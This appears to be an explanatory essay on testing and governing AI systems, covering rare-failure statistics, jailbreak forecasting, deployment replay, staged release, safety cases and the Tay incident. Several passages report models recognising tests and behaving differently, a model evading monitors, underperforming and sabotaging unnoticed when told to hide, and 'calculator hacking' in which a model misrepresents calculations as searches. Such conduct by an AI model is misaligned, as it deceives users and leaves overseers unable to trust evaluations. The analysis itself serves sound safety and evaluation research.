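The developer first checks that the system copes with known hazardous situations. It then searches for unknown ones, for instance by driving new routes or simulating unusual combinations of weather and traffic. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) outlines how this process turns unknown hazards into known ones. Once testers find the reflected sign, the developer can retrain the network or stop the system from operating on wet roads at night. The number of unknown hazards should fall as the search continues.

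Nobody can count the unknown situations. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard therefore requires developers to show by statistical testing that the risk from them is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Developers must also keep monitoring the system on the road, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes.

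The search works well if a few causes account for most of the danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the search may cost too much if the danger comes from a very large number of rare events. Suppose two braking systems each fail once in 10,000 trips. The first has ten triggers, each occurring once in 100,000 trips. The second has 100,000 triggers, each occurring once in a billion trips. After a million test trips, the developer of the first system has almost certainly seen all ten triggers and can remove the danger. The developer of the second has seen about 100 failures, nearly all with different triggers, so fixing them all removes only about 0.1% of the danger.

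### What a clean test can prove

A test with no failures also proves less than it seems to. If a system fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

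After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, the test is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developer tests the braking system on 10,000 pictures from 100 drives. Pictures from one drive share a road, light and weather, so if the network handles one correctly, it will probably handle the rest. The test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3%. All the vans also run the same software, so if a council paints its cycle lanes a colour that causes the network to fail, every van in the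 town may fail in the same week. And if the developer retrains the network whenever it fails, the earlier clean trials tested an older version.

### Forecasting rare replies

Developers can make a better estimate with language models because they can send a model the same request many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that have not yet produced the behaviour can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the difference gives some warning of what a larger number of requests would produce.

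The developer first measures the elicitation probability *p* of each request in a small sample, converts each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest scores. The developer then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extends it to larger numbers of requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

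Suppose a developer tries 100 requests. The most dangerous one produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, and the tenth most dangerous once in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of different requests | Success rate of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 180 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 49 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 18 |

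With one try per request, the developer would probably have seen 100 refusals and learned nothing about this trend.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, because some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It was too optimistic 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method.

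Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Sampling that many replies takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate the individual probabilities and suggests using the results in such forecasts.

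The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the sample, but people trying to break a model change their requests when the first ones fail. The developer must also specify in advance which behaviour to count. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate how often a foreseeable kind of failure will occur, but it would not have revealed that a model trained on insecure code might praise rule by machines.

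### Attacking the system and replaying ordinary use

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. With a language model, they look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Red-teaming is good at finding the worst a system can do, but it does not show how often those failures will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that determined red-teamers can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if they look in the wrong place.

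According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, the company checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, ran new rounds of automated attacks, and had people inside and outside the company look for more jailbreaks. It also requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a new model.

OpenAI has also begun to replay ordinary conversations, as described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. One program searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released,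 the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that replays conversations with a new model to predict how often it will misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replay usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that caused trouble in the past. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The replay's typical forecast of a rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

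For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better when rates changed, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a replay can reveal a new kind of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they used that model to replay old conversations. But they ran the search after the release, when they already knew about the problem.

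A replay of this size cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, such a behaviour could still occur thousands of times daily. Outside researchers also have no access to a company's conversations. When OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to make a rough check of a company's forecasts, which matters for accountability when only the company would otherwise check them.

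### When a model recognises the test

All these tests are meant to show how a system will behave in use. A van's braking system cannot distinguish a dummy cyclist on a test track from a real one, but a language model may be able to recognise a test, because test questions often look artificial, and may then behave differently.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When a test and a real conversation were paired at random, the models rated the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Models that can tell the difference when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers treat their results as an upper limit. That limit holds only if the models answered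 honestly, which nobody has checked.

Developers cannot easily tell whether a model has noticed a test without being told about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that internal activity in all six open models they examined differed between test questions and ordinary conversations. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal difference was also a poor predictor of which replies would contain such a sign. The difference may reflect the style of the questions rather than recognition of a test, but a developer cannot take the absence of a sign in the replies as proof that a model has not noticed the test.

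The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the experiments. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and this changed how often the model took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity, and the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues concluded that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, which could explain the mixed results.

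If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, the results can be misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but in only 0.2% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of them. The developer will measure a rate of 0.56%, less than a third of the real one, and a larger test would not correct the error. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model may behave worse when it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that they were in a test and were looking for information about its scorer.

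Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a new model's alignment. The model had so frequently mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Designers can make tests more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100% of the traditional tests. Designers can also adjust a model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activity until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers already knew which difference to remove because they had trained it into the model.

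### Release in stages, monitoring and rollback

A model may be able to recognise any test other than real use, so developers often release a system to a small group of users first. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, and the full service will have a million uses a day. The system would fail about ten times a day if it were released to everyone, but only about once in ten days if it were released to 1% of users. The smaller release limits the harm but delays the discovery. After ten days there would still be a 37% chance that the fault had not appeared. A small release is also poor at revealing harms that develop slowly or that need many users or agents at once.

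Staged release helps only if someone monitors how the system behaves. OpenAI has added automatic monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, and its internal monitoring also covers the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes in that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

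In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a monitor that relies partly on written reasoning will also raise fewer flags if that reasoning reveals less. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that the model's ability to recognise tests limits what the alignment results can show.

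When monitoring finds a fault, the developer can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. A rollback stops further harm, but it cannot undo decisions people have already made on bad advice. It also may not restore the old behaviour, which depends on the system's instructions and stored notes as well as its parameters. To roll back reliably, a developer has to keep copies of all three.

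### Safety cases

A developer with results from several methods still has to decide whether they justify a release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents one for a learned braking system that detects pedestrians.

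For the delivery van, the main claim might be that the braking system is acceptably safe in towns, in dry weather, with a licensed driver at the wheel. Narrower claims would support it: that the engineers have dealt with every hazard their analysis found, that the system misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, and that the company will hear about failures within a day. Each claim needs evidence. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the test pictures came from only 100 drives.

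*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain in this way why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not cover companies that build products on those models. A delivery company with a chatbot would therefore not have to make such a case, even though the company helps determine what the chatbot does.

If an advanced language model can recognise when it is being tested, many claims about it may be unreliable, because so much of the evidence comes from tests. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each test's results, how easily models recognise the test. A safety case cannot make up for weak evidence, and a developer eager to release may write a persuasive one anyway. But it records what the developer claimed to know and on what grounds, which helps anyone who later has to decide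 whether a harm was foreseeable.

### Systems that change after release

A safety case describes one version of a system, and a learning system may have a new version every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, faced this problem with devices that contain AI. Requiring a new application for every update would make patients wait for improvements, but the original authorisation would mean little if makers could change their devices freely.

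The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer includes the plan in its first application, and the FDA authorises the changes in advance, as Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, explains. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, sets out. For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, they might read as follows:

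- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the software on pictures from new models of scanner. It will not add other diseases.
- **The protocol for making them.** It will test each new version on 2,000 scans that played no part in training. It will release the version only if the software finds at least 95% of strokes, both overall and on each type of scanner, and will otherwise keep the old one.
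- **The assessment of their impact.** Retraining should help hospitals with new scanners, but it could make the software worse on old ones, which is why the protocol tests each type separately.

The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some other changes still require a new application. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, according to Knobbe Martens, another law firm.

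A plan of this sort limits how far retraining can change the software, though it does not predict what the retrained software will do. It also sets the test before the manufacturer has a new version it wants to sell. OpenAI's flattering update shows why the test should be set first, since the company had set no limit on flattery that would have stopped the release.

The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the device. If a hospital starts using software designed for adults on children's scans, the software has not changed, so the plan offers no protection.

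## How can designers prepare for uses nobody planned?

How much a maker should do about a new use, such as the hospital's use of adult stroke software on children, depends on what designers owe users, and philosophers of design disagree about that.

### What a designer owes to users

In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) hold that a designer supplies a plan as well as an object. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, some of which involve handling the object. The plan for a hairdryer is to plug it in, switch it on, move the warm air over wet hair, switch it off and unplug it. The designer starts with the user's goal and works out a plan for reaching it. She then describes an object that makes the plan work, and explains the plan through a manual, a demonstration or training. Afterwards she observes some of the users, and if they do not reach the goal, she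 can change the plan, the object or the explanation.

On this account, a designer who does not explain the plan has not finished the job. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, imagines a woman whose new car differs from her old one only in having a catalytic converter. She fills it with leaded petrol as before, and the petrol clogs the converter. The car's poor performance is her own fault if the maker told her to change fuel, but not if she had no way of knowing.

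Users also invent plans. Gardeners, for example, discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables. Houkes says that users who devise such a plan and pass it on are acting as designers. Drivers who teach their colleagues to hold a van on a slope with its automatic braking system would then share responsibility for that use. Houkes also distinguishes improper use from ineffective use. An improper use departs from the professional designer's plan, which society and the law favour, but it may still work well. As a first approximation, his account judges plans by whether they are effective and efficient and leaves out safety, which is a large omission for a braking system.

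Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, had already argued that a designer's intentions do not determine what an object is for. He calls the opposite belief the "designer fallacy". Inventors first meant the typewriter to help people with poor sight and the telephone to serve as a kind of hearing aid. A hammer can be a paperweight or a murder weapon. Ihde accepts that an object's possible uses are limited, since an optical telescope cannot pick up radio waves. Houkes would accept all these examples, but he and Ihde disagree about how much weight the original plan deserves, and therefore about how designers should spend their time.

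Ihde advises designers to spend less effort predicting how a product will be used and more watching how people use it. They should try it on different kinds of users, including people with no expertise, and investigate the first signs of harm immediately. Early X-ray pictures sometimes required exposures of up to 70 minutes. Doctors soon noticed skin burns, but they were slow to shorten the exposures and to shield technicians with lead. Ihde retells a story about a 1920 meeting of radiologists where almost everyone at the table had lost at least one hand and could not cut the chicken they were served.

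In *Designing for Appropriation*, Dix (2007) welcomes unplanned uses. When people open paint tins with screwdrivers or email web links to themselves, he takes it as a sign that they have made the tool their own. A designer cannot plan for such uses but "can design to allow the unexpected". In one of his examples, the administrator of an online bookshop wanted a way to mark incomplete orders. The designers gave her icons with no fixed meaning and a blank field for notes. Staff later used them to track which books needed reordering, which a simple "incomplete" box would not have allowed.

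Dix illustrates his guidelines with only two small projects, neither of which could have hurt anybody. He accepts that people must operate safety-critical systems exactly as their designers intended. He still wants the designers of those systems to explain what each control is for, because people bypass controls they do not understand.

These views lead to different precautions for the van. Vermaas and Houkes would have the maker tell drivers to keep using the handbrake. Ihde would have the maker watch drivers unloading on real hills, where it might discover that they had stopped using it. Dix would have the dashboard show that the system holds the van only while the camera detects the wall, so that drivers could see why the trick will fail in the dark. The maker can take all these precautions only because it knows what the van is for.

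### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to "conduct research on conversational understanding", Motherboard reported. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl, according to O'Reilly. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) quotes its tagline, "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets", and explains that it learned by analysing users' tweets and incorporating their language. Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China.

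Within a day, Tay had denied the Holocaust and tweeted that black people should be put in concentration camps. Users had dictated some of its statements. The Guardian, which O'Reilly quotes, reported that people had encouraged Tay to repeat variations on "Hitler was right". A news story copied on the site techyes says it was generally believed that members of the message board 4chan had misused Tay's "repeat after me" function. The story adds that Tay later began to adopt pro-Nazi and anti-feminist positions. Tay did not always need much encouragement. It made a crude remark about a singer after a reporter for MIT Technology Review doubted that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry.

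Microsoft suspended Tay's account in less than 24 hours. By then the chatbot had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the company spent hours deleting the worst tweets.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on March 25 for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". He wrote that Microsoft had installed filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". *Unintended by Design* argues that people use the term "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. Lee did accept full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility, but he did not explain what the oversight was (Fortune,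 2016), so nobody outside Microsoft could judge how easy it would have been to foresee.

In his Quartz interview that September, Nadella compared the episode to an attack that floods a website with traffic. Developers now had to protect the material a system learns from as well as its servers. He also said that Tay was a research prototype, and complained that the media no longer distinguished prototypes from finished products. That is a poor defence, because the tweets were just as offensive to readers either way. Later, at the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella accepted a stricter standard. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* quotes him as saying that "we need to be able to in fact foresee these attacks".

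### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that any software that keeps learning from the public can be taught bad behaviour, so its developer should expect this to happen. Microsoft may not have foreseen the particular attack on its chatbot Tay, but they argue it should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen. Adapting the proverb about ignorance of the law, they hold that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse.

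The proverb that ignorance of the law is no excuse does not apply well here, because a developer cannot look up everything a learning system will do the way a citizen can look up the law. Ignorance of facts often does excuse people. Somebody who flips a light switch and sets off an explosion is excused because she had no warning. But a developer who knows that she cannot predict a system has been warned, so she has to take precautions suited to how little she can predict.

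The warning is also too general for developers to decide from it alone which systems to hold back, because every system that learns in public might do something unexpected. Wolf and colleagues partly accept this consequence. They prefer "boringly predictable" software and think developers should restrict the use of self-modifying programs.

Wolf and colleagues' case against Microsoft is stronger when it rests on what the company knew. Lee's account shows that Microsoft expected abuse. A function that repeats whatever a user types can produce a racist tweet without learning anything, and anyone who imagined one hostile user could have predicted that. If dictation accounts for most of the offensive tweets, Tay is weaker evidence about the dangers of learning than they suppose, but better evidence of poor preparation. Learning would matter more for the offensive tweets Tay wrote without dictation.

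Microsoft's best defence is that XiaoIce had forty million users without a similar scandal, which is more experience than most developers have before a launch. But those users were in China, and Nadella told Quartz that social conversation there is different. Developers can learn little from one population about another that behaves differently.

Wolf and colleagues also say that Microsoft should, at a minimum, have had people monitor Tay for the first 24 hours. They claim this would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. That would require people to approve each tweet before Tay sent it. At 96,000 tweets a day, Tay produced about 67 a minute. A reviewer who needed ten seconds for each could handle six a minute, so about eleven reviewers would have been needed at any one time. Microsoft could easily have managed that. The reviewers would probably have caught tweets praising Hitler,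 though they would have missed some other offensive tweets.

They also recommend the approach of Candid, a social network whose software learned to recognise hostile posts instead of writing its own. This avoids most of the danger, but it gives up more than they admit, because software that only classifies other people's words does not learn to hold a conversation, which was the purpose of Tay.

### Products without a set purpose

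Tay had a narrow purpose, but the makers of current chatbots release them for almost anything a person can type. Vermaas and Houkes describe a designer who checks the result of a use against the goal she planned for. A general-purpose model has no such goal, since each user brings a new one. Its developer can test how well it writes code or answers medical questions, but no list of tests covers everything people will ask. The legal idea of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also assumes an intended purpose from which a use can depart. The hospital departed from the stated purpose of its stroke software, but someone who talks to a chatbot because he is lonely isn't departing from any purpose its makers set.

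Nadella told Quartz that Microsoft could not know all the use cases for the image and speech recognition that other companies build into their products. His point applies even more to a chatbot before its release. It is less convincing after release, because the company running the service can study the conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) used a language model to summarise a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, group similar ones together and name each group. Analysts saw the groups but not the conversations. Developing websites and apps made up over 10% of use, education over 7%, and business strategy nearly 6%. In some of the smaller groups, people were interpreting dreams, preparing for disasters or playing *Dungeons & Dragons*.

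Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied more than a million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). A program sorted messages into categories the researchers had written beforehand. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of use, and programming for only 4.2%. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. This method reliably counts uses that somebody has already thought of. Grouping similar conversations, as in *Clio*, is better at finding uses nobody has listed, although the groups depend on what the model treats as similar.

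Developers underestimated companionship as a use. After withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI admitted that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus for the company. Yet this kind of use was public knowledge by 2016. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a description of how people turned to the chatbot XiaoIce when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, and often told it "I love you". Some also used XiaoIce to convince their parents that they were in a relationship, a use that would have been much harder to guess.

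Estimates of how common companionship is depend on the method. In OpenAI's study, Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as emotional, with companionship and role-play together making up less than 0.5%. Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first in *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025), but he worked from posts in online forums, where people write about the uses that matter to them rather than routine ones such as correcting emails. The company studies are better evidence of frequency, but they also have gaps. OpenAI's left out users who said they were under 18, whose attachment to chatbots is a particular worry.

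ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even a 1.9% share is about 340 million messages a week. Anthropic also noticed that long conversations that began as coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship, so even the user may not have planned that use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Millions of people may depend on a use before developers can measure how common it is. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people rely on the technology in their lives and work, so changing it is slow and expensive.

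The dilemma applies even to software. A company can replace a chatbot overnight, but the habits people have formed around it are harder to change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, offers a way of living with the dilemma in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). If there is little experience of a technology in use, so that nobody can assess its risks and benefits from experience, releasing it is an experiment on society. The question is then whether the experiment is a responsible one. A developer does not have to predict every effect, but has to arrange the release so that people learn about the effects while they can still do something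 about them. Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions. Four of them bear directly on unplanned uses:

| Condition | How Microsoft handled it with Tay | What makes it difficult for a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the scale gradually | After its user studies, it opened Tay to anyone on Twitter | The first users may not include those who will find the harmful uses |
| Monitor the effects | Wolf and colleagues could not tell how closely it was watching | Staff cannot read every conversation, and a harmful use may look like an ordinary one |
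| Be able and willing to stop | It withdrew Tay within 24 hours | Some users will depend on the chatbot by then |
| Inform the people taking part | Tay's profile said that it was a bot, but users had to look for this | Nobody can describe all the effects to users in advance |

Stopping an unplanned use is even harder when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies, even if it releases a better version.

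Van de Poel considers individual informed consent problematic when the experiment is on a whole society. He would instead have democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and would let the people in it be informed about it, influence it and withdraw from it. But a person who never chose to take part has no easy way to withdraw. Wolf and colleagues compare Tay with a fatal crash in which Tesla's driver-assistance system failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The Tesla driver had chosen to try the system, but the lorry driver had not. Wolf and colleagues propose review boards like those that approve university research on human subjects, and believe such a board would have objected to Tay. However, a university board judges a study with a defined purpose and plan. A board asked to approve a general-purpose chatbot would not know which uses it was approving, which is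 the same difficulty the developer faces. It could still ask who will monitor the chatbot, what evidence would lead the company to withdraw it, and who has the authority to do so.

### Limits, stages and reports

Developers try to meet these conditions mainly by restricting what a system will do, admitting users in stages and collecting reports of problems. Each of these methods can also stop people from finding good uses that nobody planned.

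After Tay's failure, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", MIT Technology Review reported. That would have blocked some of the worst tweets, but it would also have stopped Tay from answering a pupil who asked what the Holocaust was. It would still have let through the crude remark about the singer.

More sophisticated filters make fewer mistakes, but they can still block more legitimate messages than abusive ones because most users are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attempts at abuse. A filter that catches 95 of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of the other messages would block 999 legitimate messages a day, more than ten for every attempt it stops. That is reasonable if the attempts could lead to deaths, but not if they would produce rude jokes. The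 wrongly blocked messages are also likely to include a large share of unusual requests, since filters are trained on few examples of those, and new uses begin as unusual requests. Limits on a few severe harms therefore block far fewer legitimate uses than a list of approved purposes, which would rule out every use the developer had not thought of.

Admitting users in stages sacrifices fewer uses, because it delays them instead of forbidding them. It also directly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, since a developer can change a product more easily when few people rely on it. Nadella mentioned a version of this to Quartz when he asked whether to launch on one body of conversation first "and watch". How well this works depends largely on who the first users are. Microsoft's studies included diverse groups, but people who volunteer to help a company are unlikely to behave like members of 4chan.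 Designers who follow Ihde's advice to include different kinds of users would have to include hostile ones, and lonely ones who will still be talking to the chatbot months later.

A reporting channel is free for users, but it produces a skewed sample of problems. People report insults and faults. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot as his only friend may have no complaint, and a person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot may not know that one was involved. Wolf and colleagues say that a web page for reporting problems is not enough, and usage studies confirm that companies can learn a good deal that nobody reports.

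Reporting channels could also collect good uses, which companies have less reason to fear than harmful ones. Dix describes onCue, a program that offered to look up any name or postcode a user copied from a document. One enthusiast wanted to look up things that were not in a document, so he opened an empty one, typed the words and copied them. He was proud of the trick and did not think of it as a problem to report. The designers learned of it only when somebody interviewed him, and they added a search box to the next version.

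## Can a learning machine cause harm for which nobody is to blame?

A maker can analyse a system's hazards, test it, release it in stages and watch how people use it, and the system may still cause harm that nobody predicted. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name, Andreas Matthias argued that with some learning machines it would then be unjust to blame anybody.

### Matthias's argument

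Matthias begins with ordinary objects. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode. For a more complicated machine, an operating manual supplies this shared understanding. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We may justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between courses of action in the light of them.
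2. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the machine while it behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so no manual can specify what it will do.
4. The manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour either, since that now depends on what happens after the sale.
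5. For some of what the machine does, therefore, neither of them has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office building whose elevators learn traffic patterns to keep waiting times short. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer replies that the elevators had changed their own settings since installation, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors while it learns.

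Matthias traces the loss of control to changes in programming. A traditional programmer is a "coder", who writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. With a neural network, she can discover what the system has learned only by testing it, and if it keeps learning in use, even those test results go out of date. In genetic programming, which breeds programs by varying and selecting them, the machine writes the code itself. An autonomous agent may then act where its maker cannot watch it. By then the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms", and part of her control has passed to the environment. Matthias thinks society cannot simply refuse such machines, because simpler programs could not control traffic or explore planets.

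The elevator example supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. Suppose the elevators carry 2,000 people in that half hour, and keeping every car away from the 34th floor saves each of the others one second. The executive waits 1,800 seconds, but the other 1,999 passengers save 1,999 seconds in total, so a system that minimises total waiting time does better by stranding him. The manufacturer could not have known who would be stranded or when, but it chose what the system would minimise. A rule that sent a car to anyone who had waited five minutes would have prevented the delay and still let the elevators learn everything else. A manufacturer can therefore control the limits of a machine's behaviour without predicting what it will do within them.

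A responsibility gap requires a harm for which blame seems fitting, and it is also unclear why anyone should want to blame somebody for the delay. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio lag, society bears the loss. A missed meeting could be bad luck of the same sort.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

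Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes such a harm. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has identified them correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow considers who should be tried instead.

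The programmer is to blame if a weapon's design was negligent. But if the makers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the makers for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

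The commanding officer is responsible when artillery shells land off target, because he accepted that risk when he ordered his men to fire. However, a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. He also rules out blaming the machine, because he thinks punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer.

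Sparrow holds that in a just war, somebody must be able to answer for each death. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families cannot learn who killed them or why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. An army could decide in advance that the officer always takes the blame, but it might punish him for something he could not control. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can disrupt the radio link.

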